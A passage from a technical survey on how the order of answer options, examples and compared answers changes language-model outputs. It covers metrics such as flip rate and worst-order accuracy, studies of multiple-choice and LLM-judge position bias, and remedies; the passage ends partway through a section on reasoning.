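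The order of labelled examples should not matter if someone drew them at random from one stable source. It should matter if, for instance, a website's moderators tightened their rules halfway through, because the latest labels are then the best guide to the next one. The prompt may look the same in both cases, so whoever writes the specification needs to know where the examples came from.

Chlon, Khamis and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs are Bayesian in Expectation, Not Realization*, found that the same position signal can be a nuisance in one task and essential in another. They changed only the position numbers in a seven-billion-parameter Qwen model, restarting the count at each example so that the position encoding no longer showed which example came first. In a prediction task with exchangeable examples, the variance of the predictions across orders fell about 21-fold, while the average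 loss rose only from 0.616 to 0.636. In a task that gave the first example a special meaning, the loss rose from 0.12 to 0.66, equivalent to the typical probability of the right answer falling from 88% to 52%.

### Premises and idioms

The order of premises doesn't affect whether an argument is valid. "All whales are mammals" and "Moby is a whale" imply that Moby is a mammal whichever comes first, because "P and Q" is equivalent to "Q and P". A reader can still find an argument easier to follow when its premises are in the order a proof uses them, since each conclusion can be drawn as soon as its grounds appear. If the premises are shuffled, the reader has to search for the ones each step needs. Shuffling makes the correct answer harder to find but doesn't change it, so a model that fails only on the shuffled version has made a mistake, though an understandable one.

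This assumes that each premise is complete in itself. In "It lives in the Pacific", "it" has no referent if the sentence comes before the one about Moby. Sentences about events often depend on their order too. "Ann left the house. Ann locked the door" implies that she was outside when she locked it, and the reverse order suggests that she locked it from the inside or left by another door.

In some texts, the order is a large part of the content. A Chinese idiom about spoiling something by overdoing it reads, character by character, "draw snake add feet". For the OrderProbe benchmark in *How Order-Sensitive Are LLMs?*, Kang, He and colleagues (2026) collected 3,543 four-character expressions from Chinese, Japanese and Korean, each with one conventional order. They scrambled every expression in all 23 other ways and asked twelve models to restore it. They chose fixed expressions because a scrambled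 sentence often has several valid arrangements, which makes automatic marking difficult.

When the models answered without writing out their reasoning, they restored between 12% and 31% of the scrambled expressions. DeepSeek-V3.2 did best when asked to reason first, improving from 20% to 62%. Kang and colleagues ran these tests between October 2025 and January 2026, so newer models may do better. The models often explained an expression's meaning correctly while getting its order wrong.

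A model that treated an idiom's four characters as a set couldn't tell the idiom from its scrambled versions. This would be a problem if the task were to read the characters as written, but not if it were to restore the idiom, because all 24 orders have the same right answer.

### Telling legitimate from spurious dependence

To classify a dependence, imagine an expert who also knows how the elements came to be in their present order. If a permutation wouldn't change the expert's answer, it belongs in the specification, and a model that changes its answer has a spurious dependence on order. In terms of probability, the order is irrelevant to the answer $y$ if it adds nothing to the contents:

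$$P(y\mid \text{contents},\text{order})=P(y\mid\text{contents}).$$

If reordering the input would change an expert's answer, the order carries information, such as a date or a search rank. An evaluator can write that information into the elements and reorder them again. If the expert's answer no longer changes but the model's still does, the model's remaining dependence on order is spurious.

A legitimate dependence on order can also be too strong. In the search example, being ranked first rather than fourth justified odds of 6 to 1. A model that still chooses the first document when the wording favours the fourth by 20 to 1 is giving rank too much weight.

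Some cases stay disputed because people may not want a model to use the evidence that order provides. Before Canaverde and colleagues shuffled their options, being second was evidence that an option was correct, so the order was relevant by the formula above. But a model that exploited this would have gained marks without knowing any law. That is a good reason to forbid the shortcut in an exam, which is meant to measure knowledge. It's less clear how a shopping agent should treat a platform's product order, which might reflect quality, payment by the seller, or both.

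Whether the order of search results should matter is disputed for another reason. One of Facet-Probe's tests shuffles documents and presents them as a ranked list. A model that gives more weight to the top document is then relying on a normally informative cue that the tester has made false. Whether its changed answers count as errors depends on how reasonable it was to rely on the ranking. Chlon and colleagues were more cautious and used only permutations of retrieved evidence that roughly preserve the retrieval order. A tester who wants to shuffle freely can remove most of the ambiguity by stating in the prompt that the documents are in random order.

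## How is order sensitivity measured, and how large is it in recent models?

An evaluator first decides which permutations preserve the meaning, then runs the model on some of them and counts how many answers change. Suppose a model answers five invented questions about capital cities, each in four orders. The table lists its answers by content.

| Capital of | Order 1 | Order 2 | Order 3 | Order 4 |
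|---|---|---|---|---|
| France | Paris | Paris | Paris | Paris |
| Australia | Canberra | Sydney | Canberra | Canberra |
| Turkey | Istanbul | Ankara | Ankara | Istanbul |
| Canada | Toronto | Toronto | Toronto | Toronto |
| Brazil | Rio | São Paulo | Rio | Rio |

The model gives more than one answer for Australia, Turkey and Brazil, so the flip rate is 3 out of 5, or 60%. The share of invariant predictions is the remaining 40%. Nine of the 20 answers are right, so average accuracy over orders is 45%. Worst-order accuracy counts a question only if the model gets it right in every order. The model does this only for France, so worst-order accuracy is 20%.

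With $N$ questions, a set $\Pi$ of tested orders, and $a_{i\pi}$ equal to 1 if the answer to question $i$ in order $\pi$ is right and 0 otherwise, the two accuracies are

$$\text{average}=\frac{1}{N|\Pi|}\sum_{i}\sum_{\pi\in\Pi}a_{i\pi},\qquad \text{worst-order}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_i\min_{\pi\in\Pi}a_{i\pi}.$$

Worst-order accuracy can be lower than the accuracy in any single order. In this example, the model gets at least two of the five questions (40%) right in each of the four orders, but its worst-order accuracy is 20% because an adversary can pick a separate order for each question.

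The flip rate doesn't measure whether answers are right. The answer to the Canada question never changes but is always wrong, and the answer to the Brazil question changes but is never right. *Reducing Permutation Sensitivity in Multimodal Large Language Models* (Cheng, Zhang and Qiu, 2026) reports the same metrics for LLaVA-1.5, a small model that reads images and text, on 191 visual questions with the answer options in every possible order. Without option letters, the model gave the same answer in every order on 61.3% of the questions, but that answer was right on only 28.3% of the questions and wrong on 33%.

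### How many orders to test

In the invented test, orders 1 and 4 produce identical answers, so testing only those two would give a flip rate of zero. Adding order 3 exposes a changed answer for Turkey and raises the rate to 20%. Adding order 2 exposes changed answers for Australia and Brazil and raises it to 60%. Further orders can't lower the rate, because a question that has received two different answers still counts as flipped. For the same reason, they can't raise worst-order accuracy.

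Testing only a few orders misses many of the questions whose answers change with order. *Maya a1* (2026) ran a decision model in three orders on questions with three options, five orders on those with five, and six on those with twelve. Two random orders exposed 77% of the three-option questions that flipped across the full set of tested orders, 56% of the five-option questions and 48% of the twelve-option questions. Four orders exposed 92% for five options and 82% for twelve. These percentages are overestimates, because a question that flips only in an untested order counts as stable.

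However, as more orders are tried, the share of questions whose answer changes at least once grows more slowly than it would if the changes were independent. In *Option Order and Labels in Jev-Style Visual Decisions* (2026), random shuffles changed 24.4% of a model's answers about satellite images. With independent changes, 75% of the questions would get a different answer in at least one of five shuffles. Only 47% did, because the changes were concentrated on the same questions.

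Flip rates from different studies are therefore hard to compare unless the studies used the same number of orders. Liu and colleagues also report a pairwise flip rate, the share of pairs of orders that yield different answers, which does not inherently rise as more orders are tested. In the invented test, it is 10 pairs out of 30, or 33%.

### Position, item or chance?

Many tests compare the published order of multiple-choice options with a single shuffle. If the shuffle moves Zurich from D to A and the model's answer changes from Paris to Zurich, the cause could be position bias, a reaction specific to that question, or chance. Counting such changes over many questions doesn't show how much each cause contributes.

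Separating the causes of changed answers takes more runs. Repeating the same order shows how often answers change by chance. Running all 24 orders of four options puts each option in each position six times, so a preference for an option's content spreads evenly across the positions. If answers still concentrate in one position across many questions, the model has a position bias (or a label bias, if the letters stay with the positions). Changes beyond chance that don't favour any position are item effects.

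Ok and colleagues prove that a common bias score mixes two of these in an exact way. The score is the standard deviation, across letters, of each letter's share of all answers. When every option appears equally often in every place, a question that never flips adds the same amount to each letter, so only the flipping questions can make the shares uneven. It follows that

$$\text{bias score}=\text{flip rate}\times\text{positional skew},$$

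where the skew is the same standard deviation computed on the flipping questions alone. Suppose one model flips on 20% of four-option questions and answers A in 40% of its runs on those, with the rest split evenly. Another flips on 40% and answers A in 32.5%. Both end up answering A 28% of the time overall, and both score 0.017, although the second flips twice as often.

One factor can change while the other barely does in real models too. *A, B, C, or Stable?* (2026) found that a Llama model flipped on 54.7% of questions when it answered directly and on 53.3% in a variant with reasoning, but the spread of its accuracy across the letters of the correct option fell from 5.6 points to 0.8. A tester who measured only the spread would have concluded that reasoning had eliminated the model's order sensitivity.

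Average accuracy can hide flips just as well. In *More Choices, Fewer Decisions* (2026), two random orders of the candidate labels gave the same answer on only 58 to 78% of items whose labels form a scale, while accuracy moved by less than one point. (Shuffling a scale also removes a helpful cue, so some of those changes may be understandable.)

### The same-order control

Even at temperature 0, a commercial model can return different answers to identical requests. Paruchuri and colleagues therefore sent the same order six times and subtracted the flip rate of these repeats from the flip rate over six different orders. Two years earlier, Shi, Ma and Vosoughi had measured how consistently language models repeat their judgments of pairs of answers in *Judging the Judges* (2024).

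| Test | Model | Flips over six orders | Flips over six repeats |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical images | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 10% | 3% |
| Medical images | Gemini 3 Flash | 14% | 10% |
| Medical evidence passages | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 20% | 11% |
| Medical evidence passages | Gemini 3 Flash | 21% | 15% |

Reordering adds flips in all four rows, but most of Flash's flips would have appeared without it. On answer options from MMLU-Pro, a harder successor to MMLU, between 51% and 75% of the flips were in excess of those seen when the same order was repeated. Paruchuri and colleagues ran this temperature-0 control only on the two Gemini models, so it is unknown how much of the other models' flip rates is due to chance.

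The control, which repeats the prompt in the same order, needs as many calls as the test that varies the order. If a model answers "Paris" 90% of the time in every order, the chance of at least one disagreement rises from 18% with two calls to 47% with six. Comparing the flip rate across six orders with the flip rate across two repeats would make chance variation look like a large order effect.

The difference between the two flip rates is also not the share of questions that flip because of order. An uncertain question can flip in both the reordered and the repeated runs and cancel out, and the difference can even be negative. The repeats also measure chance in only one order, and the same question may be close to a coin toss in another. At temperatures above zero, chance accounts for much of the flip rate. For answer options, the gap between reordered and repeated runs shrank from about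 five percentage points at temperature 0 to about two. The order effect may have shrunk by less, since counting disagreements can miss small shifts in probability.

### Near-perfect scores

*Position Bias is Hidden Behind Ceiling Effects* (Tamba, 2026) presents a tool that tests for position bias by running each question in every order. Tamba applied it to GPT-4o mini, Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Grok 3 on five MMLU subjects, using 24,000 calls at temperature 0. Tamba registered predictions before seeing half of the data.

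The tool uses a chi-squared test, which compares observed counts with those expected if position made no difference. Take 50 four-option questions in all 24 orders, which makes 1,200 answers, or 300 expected in each place. Suppose a model is right 90% of the time and all its 120 errors consist of picking the first option. The first place then gets 420 answers and the others 260 each, so

$$\chi^2=\frac{120^2+3\times 40^2}{300}=64,$$

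far above the usual threshold of 7.8. Now suppose the model is right 99% of the time and its 12 errors have the same cause. The counts are 312 and 296, and χ² is 0.64. The test finds nothing, although position caused every single error. (The threshold assumes independent answers, which 24 answers to one question aren't, so a careful test would be less sensitive still.)

Tamba could detect position bias only in models with a base accuracy between roughly 60% and 95%. Below that range, the difficulty of the task obscured the signal. Within it, some weaker models showed a steady decline from option A to option D, and a narrow group of models showed a drop at D. Frontier models score above the range on MMLU, and Tamba interprets the absence of a signal there as "not measurable, not unbiased".

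The band depends on the size of the test as well as on the model. With about 610 questions instead of 50, the model with 99% accuracy would reach the threshold. High accuracy also limits how many questions can flip on this test, because a question can flip only if the model answers it wrong in at least one order. Ok and colleagues use this to bound the flip rate over K orders by K(1 − A), where A is the average accuracy. At 99% accuracy over four orders, at most 4% of questions can flip. The hidden bias matters once the model faces questions it finds hard.

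### Facet-Probe

Facet-Probe includes harder questions and more kinds of order. Between 4 and 25 May 2026, Paruchuri and colleagues used 12 datasets to test 18 models that read both text and images, in more than 400,000 runs. Six were closed models from Google, Anthropic and OpenAI, and twelve were open-weight models with up to 38 billion parameters. The researchers presented each item in six random orders, repeating some if fewer than six distinct orders existed. The image figures below exclude questions that refer to an image's position.

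| What moves | Mean flip rate of 18 models | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Highest of any model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text and images together | 50% | 25% | 84% |
| Evidence passages | 41% | 13% | 72% |
| Answer options | 36% | 11% | 79% |
| Ranked documents | 26% | 8% | 41% |
| Images | 24% | 10% | 58% |

None of the models was order-invariant. Gemini 3.1 Pro was the most stable, with an average flip rate of 13.4% over the five kinds, followed by Claude Opus 4.7 at 17%. The smallest Qwen3.5 model had a flip rate of 62%.

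The rows differ in dataset and scoring as well as in what is reordered, so the effects of different kinds of reordering can't be cleanly ranked from them. In the first row, a language model judged whether six written answers were equivalent. On 181 questions with short factual answers, this method gave the Gemini models flip rates 5 to 11 points higher than a direct check of whether correctness changed. Some difference is expected, because the direct check misses changes from one wrong answer to another.

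More capable models flipped less, with a rank correlation of −0.95 (at −1, the ranking by capability would be the exact reverse of the ranking by flip rate). Paruchuri and colleagues caution that they calculated both quantities from the same answers and that many of the models are related. Ok and colleagues also found a correlation of −0.95 across 41 open-weight models on 12 text benchmarks, and −0.94 when they measured accuracy and flips on different questions. The bound K(1 − A) alone doesn't explain the correlation, which was still −0.88 on four-option tests with accuracy of 75% or less, where the bound permits any flip rate.

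These results seem to conflict with those of Li and colleagues, who call models that reason at length nearly immune to position bias. Facet-Probe's closed models still flipped even though they had a reasoning budget. But Li and colleagues measured how much total accuracy changes as the correct answer moves, which misses flips that cancel out. On English multiple-choice questions without extended reasoning, this change averaged 20.7 points for a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 model and 4.4 for GPT-5.2. In Chinese, it was 20.8 points for GPT-5.2, so a low figure in one language may not carry over to another.

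Facet-Probe also tested whether models' stated confidence predicts how often their answers change. Seven models read medical evidence in stages and stated their confidence. A confidence of 90% would suggest that the answer changes about 10% of the time. The actual rate of change, or flip rate, exceeded estimates of this kind by 9 percentage points for Claude Opus 4.7 and by 62 for ChatGPT 5.4-mini.

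#### The item-response model

To compare the kinds of order, Paruchuri and colleagues adapted a method from exam statistics. An item-response model explains each result by the ability of the test-taker and the difficulty of the question. Their version adds two terms for order:

$$\operatorname{logit}(p)=\alpha\,(\theta-\beta-\delta-\gamma).$$

Here logit(p) is the logarithm of the odds of success, θ is the language model's ability, β is the question's difficulty, and α is how sharply the question separates strong models from weak ones. γ is a shift for one question in one order, and δ is a shift for one of the six order numbers across a whole dataset. In the fit that compares kinds of order, success means that the model gives its own most frequent answer, whether right or wrong.

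The typical size of γ ranged from 0.088 for answer options to 0.265 for mixed text and images. Suppose α is 1 and a model gives its usual answer 80% of the time. A shift of 0.088 against that answer lowers the rate to 78.6%, and a shift of 0.265 lowers it to 75.4%. These effects are small because γ is the same for all 18 models, so it captures only the order effects that the models share, and the analysis counts an effect specific to one model as chance.

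The paper calls δ systematic bias, but δ doesn't measure preference for a position, because the orders are random and order number 3 of one question is unrelated to order number 3 of another. Outside the mixed tests, δ was at most 0.022 on average, but a model that strongly favours the first option could also score that low. In the mixed tests, δ was 4.8, which may partly reflect the language model that did the scoring.

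#### Remedies and null results

The most promising prompt change had the model rewrite the evidence in a standard form before answering. On medical evidence, this cut Gemini 3.1 Pro's flip rate from 30% to 18% but raised Gemini 3 Flash's from 26% to 30%. Neither model improved on visual mathematics. Adding a step that reconciled several passes brought Pro back up to 29% and Flash to 40%. Warning the model about order raised flip rates by an average of two points across five models.

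Longer reasoning reduced order sensitivity where it was high. Raising Pro's reasoning budget from about 1,000 to 24,000 tokens lowered its flip rate on the medical evidence from 41% to 28%, but its flip rate on MMLU-Pro stayed near 11%. These tests used 50 or 100 questions each, so small differences could be due to chance.

Paruchuri and colleagues also compared ways of using several runs, averaged over 26 combinations of Gemini model, dataset and kind of order.

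| Policy | Runs | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Answer once | 1 | 62.9% |
| Answer only if two runs agree | 2 | 64.8% of those answered |
| Majority of three | 3 | 64.8% |
| Majority of six | 6 | 64.0% |

The second policy left a fifth of the items unanswered, and if those counted as wrong, its accuracy would be lower than that of a single run. It suits a system that can pass doubtful cases to a person or a stronger model. Disagreement is a sensible trigger for this because questions whose answers flip tend to be the ones a model gets wrong. In *Maya a1*, the base model averaged 41.6% accuracy on those questions and 78.6% on the rest.

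The two Gemini models' sensitivity to order varied widely by task. When a request made clear which software tool to use, reordering the tool descriptions changed none of 200 results. On harder tool requests, reordering changed the results on 52% of items for one model and 55% for the other. Reordering worked examples changed at most 0.5% of answers on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, but 32 to 54% of results on a programming test.

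#### Newer models

Ok and colleagues have since tested three newer OpenAI models on MMLU. They compared calls in pairs, whether the input was repeated unchanged or reordered, so both conditions had the same number of chances to produce different answers.

| Model | Disagreement, same order | Disagreement, different orders | Flip rate over four orders |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 1.7% | 1.6% | 3.6% |
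| GPT-5.6 Terra | 6.2% | 6.7% | 11.6% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 16.8% | 21.0% | 34.2% |

Only GPT-6 Luna changed its answer clearly more often when the order changed than when it stayed the same. Much of its 34.2% change rate would probably appear even without reordering. GPT-6.1 Sol's result is encouraging, but MMLU is an easy test, and Tamba argues that a strong model's bias is hard to see on such tests.

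### Predicting instability from a few orders

Testing every question in many orders takes a lot of compute, so developers would like to test two orders and infer which questions are unstable in general. *When Does Permutation Instability Generalize?* (Du, 2026) tested this approach on reranking. Two seven-billion-parameter models, one from the Qwen family and one from the Mistral family, ranked lists of 20 films or videos, each presented in eight fixed orders.

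For each order, Du gave every item a weight that falls with its rank and is zero below tenth place. A list's instability is the variance of each item's weight across orders, summed over the items. Du correlated the instability across two probe orders with the instability across four target orders. The correlations ranged from −0.061 to 0.281 when the target orders excluded the probe orders, and from 0.600 to 0.718 when they included both.

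Much of the higher figure is arithmetic. If four orders consist of two pairs, A and B, with average weights $\mu_A$ and $\mu_B$, then

$$V_4=\tfrac12V_2(A)+\tfrac12V_2(B)+\tfrac14\lVert\mu_A-\mu_B\rVert^2.$$

The target, $V_4$, includes half of the probe's score, $V_2(A)$. If the two pairs' scores are unrelated but equally variable, and the last term is constant, the correlation between $V_2(A)$ and $V_4$ is 0.5/√0.5, or about 0.71, even though the probe does not measure the effect of any new order.

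Using four probe orders instead of two clearly improved the correlation with unseen orders for only one combination of model and dataset, the Mistral model on films, where it rose from 0.281 to 0.423. The two-order score weakly to moderately predicted how far the ranking would move if the program combined further orders, but it didn't reliably predict whether the ranking would improve. Du also used the score to choose which lists to give extra runs, but in 7 of 12 settings some alternative did at least as well with the same number of calls or fewer.

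The detection rates from *Maya a1* have the same overlap, because the two trial orders belong to the full set of orders used to define an unstable question. The rates measure how many known flips a short test would catch, not how well agreement between two orders predicts that an answer will stay the same in an untested order.

For multiple-choice questions, a single run may give a better warning of order sensitivity. Ok and colleagues tested whether the probability gap between the top two options in the original order predicted answer changes among the other orders, excluding the original answer from the comparison. In the typical case, when a question whose answer changed was randomly paired with one whose answer didn't, the first had the smaller gap 82% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. For questions the model had answered wrongly in the original order, the figure fell to 63%.

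## How do answer choices and pairwise judgments change when options are reordered?

The multiple-choice experiments began in 2023, with models that companies have since replaced. The numbers from those experiments are out of date, but researchers still use the experimental designs and argue about what explains the results.

### The best and worst order for each question

In August 2023, Pezeshkpour and Hruschka tested GPT-4 and an older OpenAI model, InstructGPT, on questions with three to five options. For each question, they used the answer key to find the option orders that suited the model best and worst. The difference between the two accuracies is the share of questions that the model gets right in some orders and wrong in others.

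| Questions | GPT-4, usual order | GPT-4, worst to best | InstructGPT, worst to best |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logical deduction | 92% | 84–97% | 25–99% |
| Common sense | 84% | 72–95% | 48–91% |
| School chemistry | 72% | 48–90% | 16–83% |
| Professional law | 66% | 53–78% | 24–74% |
| Abstract algebra | 57% | 27–80% | 2–72% |

The ranges are so wide because each question gets its own best and worst order, so a model that always answered A would range from 0 to 100%. Large gaps remained when solved examples were added to the prompt.

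Pezeshkpour and Hruschka conjecture that reordering changes a model's answer when the model is uncertain which of its top options is correct. In support, they found that the gap was larger on tests where the models made more errors, and that over 60% of GPT-4's order-sensitive questions were also order-sensitive for InstructGPT. They also asked the models whether more than one option could be a highly probable answer, and the models answered yes for over 94% of the sensitive questions. That figure would be more informative with the rate for stable questions, since a model might answer yes for nearly any question.

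In a more direct experiment, they had each model rank the options, then tested different placements of its top two. On the commonsense questions, with GPT-4's top two options placed first and last, the gap between the better and worse arrangements was 63% of the original. Keeping those two next to each other and reordering the rest left 23% of it. So the placement of the top two options accounts for much of the sensitivity, but the order of the other options also matters.

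### Labels, positions and arrangements

Zheng and colleagues moved every correct answer in MMLU to the same letter. Llama 30B, an early Meta model, scored 53% with the answers in their original order, 68% with every correct answer at A, and 41% with every correct answer at D. GPT-3.5 did best at C, with 74%, and worst at D, with 61%.

This test can't separate the effect of an option's letter from the effect of its position, so Zheng and colleagues also shuffled the letters and then removed them. As described earlier, GPT-3.5's skew on MMLU persisted when the letters were shuffled and mostly disappeared when they were removed. The same happened on ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, where the skew was 3.3 points originally, 3.7 with shuffled letters and 0.6 without letters. But in Llama 2 13B and 70B, removing the letters slightly increased the skew on both tests, which suggests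 that label bias and position bias had been partly cancelling out.

Removing the letters also forced the experimenters to change how they scored answers, so some of the drop in skew may come from the scoring. For open models, they compared the probabilities of the options' full text, adjusted for length, instead of the probabilities of four letters. Alzahrani, Alyahya and colleagues (2024), in *When Benchmarks are Targets*, also dispute the separation of label bias from position bias. When they moved options together with their letters, the change in skew varied so much between models that the result was inconclusive. When they replaced the letters with rare symbols, the bias persisted and changed unpredictably. Label bias is well established for GPT-3.5, but its share of the total bias in other models is much less certain.

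In October 2023, Zong, Yu and colleagues asked in *Fool Your (Vision and) Language Model with Embarrassingly Simple Permutations* whether any fixed preference for a letter or position could explain why answers change when options are reordered. To measure worst-order accuracy, they tried different orders of each question's options until the model made a mistake. The table shows their MMLU results, along with the accuracy when all correct answers are in the model's least favourable position.

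| Model | Original order | Correct answers in worst place | Worst order for each question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 41% | 31% | 6% |
| Llama 2 13B | 52% | 36% | 18% |
| Llama 2 70B | 65% | 62% | 33% |
| GPT-3.5 | 65% | 57% | 40% |

Someone who guessed afresh in each of 24 orders would almost never get all of them right, so worst-order scores shouldn't be compared with the 25% expected from guessing once. Zong and colleagues make this comparison when they point out that many of the scores are below 25%.

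They also argue that the scores in the last column are too low for position bias to explain, because each model scores much higher even with the correct answer in its worst position. This doesn't quite follow. Suppose a model gives the correct answer, Paris, 5 points, Zurich 4, and Budapest and a fourth city 1 each, then adds 2 points to whichever is listed first. With Paris second, the model picks Paris if Budapest is first, but picks Zurich if Zurich is first. So even a constant bonus for one position makes the order of the wrong options matter, and a test that moves only the correct answer will miss some of the loss in accuracy.

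PriDe, a method from Zheng and colleagues, estimates a model's fixed preference for each lettered answer position and removes it. Applying it to Llama 2 13B raised accuracy under the worst option order only from 18.3% to 19.3%, so that preference is probably not the main cause of the failures. Changing the option labels also changed which orders caused errors. On ARC-Challenge, the same model scored about the same with Roman numerals as with capital letters, but the correlation between its responses to the same permutations was only 0.36, compared with 0.76 between capital and lower-case letters. Most of the failures therefore seem to depend on the particular combination of question, option order and labels.

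Much of this early work, including Zheng and colleagues' tests of open models and Zong and colleagues' tests, took the model's answer from its first-token probabilities instead of from a written reply. *Look at the Text* (2024) questions this method for chat models, because their written answers can differ from their most probable letter. It finds that the written answers are more robust when the two disagree.

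### What shuffling does to a leaderboard

Alzahrani and colleagues found that shuffling the answer options changed how 11 models ranked on three MMLU subjects. They first edited the questions so that no option referred to another. Yi-6B, a small open model, fell from third place to ninth as its accuracy dropped from 41% to 33%. The chat version of Llama 2 13B gained six points and rose from ninth to fifth. The top two models kept their places, but 12 of the 55 pairs of models changed order.

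That result came from one shuffle of about 300 questions, and many of the models were within a few points of each other, so a second shuffle could well have produced a third ranking. Moving all the correct answers to one position is a less realistic test, but it had a larger effect. Llama 2 7B came last on the full benchmark with 42%, but came first with 66%, narrowly ahead of Yi-34B, when every correct answer was at A.

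Newer models still show some sensitivity to option order. *Evaluation is All You Need* (2025) reports that changing the option order or the position of the correct answer moved scores on GPQA Diamond, a small set of very hard science questions, by more than five percentage points in most cases. *There Is No Neutral Harness* (Parupudi, August 2026) compared option order with other choices an evaluator has to make. Twelve open-weight models answered 3,679 questions in 26 set-ups, which varied the option order, the prompt format and the method of reading the answer.

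In the standard set-up, the models averaged 75%. Only 60% of answers were right in all six tested orders, but the figure was lower still for prompt formats (40%) and for scoring methods (31%). Four different models came first in at least one set-up, though two of them did so only once, by one question and by three. Fixing the option order therefore removes just one source of instability, and not the largest. (The standard order also has a flaw. In one of the four benchmarks, it always lists the correct answer first.)

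### Judging two answers

A judge can see two answers in only two orders, so a complete test takes two calls. Wang, Li and colleagues ran this test in *Large Language Models are not Fair Evaluators* (May 2023). GPT-4 and ChatGPT judged pairs of answers to 80 questions, scoring each answer from 1 to 10. One answer in each pair came from Vicuna-13B, an open chat model, and the other from ChatGPT or Alpaca-13B, a weaker open model.

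| Judge | Vicuna's opponent | Vicuna wins when first | Vicuna wins when second | Verdict changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | ChatGPT | 51% | 24% | 46% |
| GPT-4 | Alpaca | 93% | 93% | 5% |
| ChatGPT | ChatGPT | 3% | 83% | 83% |
| ChatGPT | Alpaca | 38% | 90% | 53% |

When judging pairs of answers, GPT-4 favoured the first and ChatGPT the second, although both were instructed to ignore the order. Using ChatGPT as the judge and always listing Vicuna's answer second would therefore have made Vicuna beat ChatGPT.

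Shi and colleagues studied position bias systematically across 15 language-model judges and more than 150,000 judgments (final version December 2025). They measured whether a judge repeats its verdict on an identical prompt, whether it picks the same winner after the answers are swapped, and whether its changed verdicts tend to favor one position. Position bias varied widely between judges and tasks, and chance couldn't explain it. It depended strongly on the difference in quality between the answers and only weakly on their length.

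*Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries* (November 2026) found that presentation order still affects pairwise judgments. Four judges each compared 1,200 pairs of summaries in both orders. When they had to pick a winner, the share of pairs in which swapping the order changed their choice ranged from 24% for GPT-OSS-120b, an open-weight OpenAI model, to 53% for DeepSeek-V3.1.

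When a judge can answer "equal", the measured rate of inconsistency depends on how those answers are counted. Suppose a judge sees 100 pairs in both orders. It picks the same winner both times for 60 pairs, reverses itself on 15, answers "equal" once for 15 and answers "equal" both times for 10. Its reversal rate is 15% of all pairs, or 20% of the pairs where it picked a winner both times. Counting every change of verdict gives 30%. A judge can also lower its reversal rate just by answering "equal" more often.

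### Mazur's swapped stories

Lech Mazur (2026), an independent benchmark developer, released a test of this kind in April 2026. He had noticed that GPT-5.4 kept choosing the first option in his everyday comparison prompts, and he wanted to shame the laboratories into fixing it. According to *Ingest*, a set of notes on his repository, the benchmark has 27 judges and 193 pairs of stories, each pair consisting of two lightly edited versions of the same text. A judge rates both stories, picks a winner or declines to, and then repeats the process with the order swapped.

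The median judge changed its pick when the two stories were swapped in 45% of the pairs where it made a decisive choice. On average across the judges, the story shown first won 63% of the time and was rated 0.26 points higher on a seven-point scale. Mistral Large 3 instead favoured the story shown second.

The two headline figures measure different things. As with the bias score that Ok and colleagues analysed, only flips can move the first-place rate away from 50%. If $f$ is the share of pairs where the judge picks the first story twice and $s$ the share where it picks the second twice, then

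$$\text{flip rate}=f+s,\qquad \text{first-place rate}=\tfrac12+\tfrac12(f-s).$$

A judge with a flip rate of 45% and a first-place rate of 63% that sees each pair in both orders would pick the story shown first both times on 35.5% of pairs and the story shown second both times on 9.5%. About a fifth of its flips would therefore favour the story shown second.

GPT-5.4, run with high reasoning effort, had the highest flip rate, 66%. Randomness alone can't explain this, because the expected flip rate of a judge that ignores order is at most 50%. In Mazur's example about a midnight bakery, GPT-5.4 answered "1" in both orders and so chose a different story each time.

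Xiaomi's MiMo V2 Pro had the lowest flip rate, 20%, but it reached a decision on only 55% of the pairs. Mazur considers ByteDance's Seed2.0 Pro and DeepSeek V3.2 the best at combining few flips with many decisions. DeepSeek V3.2 is closely related to the model that flipped most often in the test on summaries, so a judge's results on one task are a poor predictor of its results on another.

### Near-equal answers

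Mazur's pairs are close by design, which raises the flip rate. Suppose a judge privately values two answers at x and y and adds a bonus b to the one it sees first. The first answer wins in both orders whenever

$$|x-y|<b.$$

With a bonus of 0.26, the verdict flips for every pair less than 0.26 apart and for no other pair, so the bias matters only when the answers are close in quality. Wang and colleagues saw this pattern in GPT-4. Its verdicts often changed when its scores for the two answers differed by at most one point, and were fairly stable when the scores differed by at least three.

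The position a model favours can depend on how good the options are, so treating the bias as a constant bonus for one position is too simple. *Fragile Preferences* (2025) had models compare résumés and colours. The models favoured the first option when all the options were good and later ones when the options were worse. With three options, they also showed a preference for the middle one.

How close the pairs are may also help explain why some studies find so little bias. Soumik, in another paper titled *Judging the Judges*, measured a position bias of at most 0.04 in five judges, far smaller than their preference for certain formatting styles. The average may also be this small because flips in opposite directions cancel out.

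A judge that changes its choice between two equally good stories when they are reordered violates order independence, even though neither choice is worse than the other, because its choice depends on their order rather than their quality. A person forced to choose might also pick differently on another day. Even on ordinary answers, the three human annotators in the study by Wang and colleagues matched their own majority verdict only 72% of the time on average. One order-dependent verdict does little harm, but thousands of comparisons in which one system is always listed first will produce a false winner. If the judge may answer "equal", it should do so in both orders.

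Other flips are plainly errors. *Tampered ML* (2026) planted flaws in machine-learning studies and asked models to choose between the original and the flawed version. The models often chose correctly in one order and wrongly in the other, and the errors usually came in the same order. Among the more capable models, over 86% of the correct choices came with a rationale that identified the planted flaw, so most were not lucky guesses. The figure was 92% for Claude Opus 4.6, although its position bias was among the most visible.

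### Direct answers and written reasoning

In 2023, Zheng and colleagues found that asking GPT-3.5 to reason step by step reduced its skew only from 5.5 to 4.5 points on MMLU and not at all on ARC-Challenge. The evidence from newer models is more favourable. The table shows the accuracy gaps, in percentage points, that Li and colleagues measured between the best and worst letters for the correct answer. None of these runs used a model's built-in thinking mode.

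| Model | Direct answer | With reasoning | Direct, five examples | Reasoning, five examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 1.7B | 15.3 | 5.1 | 56.9 | 5.5 |
| Qwen3 235B | 12.1 | 2.7 | 10.1 | 1.3 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 1.6 | 3.4 | 10.1 | 1.0 |
| DeepSeek-V4 | 8.1 | 1.5 | 7.2 | 1.7 |
| GPT-5.2 | 3.6 | 3.6 | 2.2 | 8.1 |

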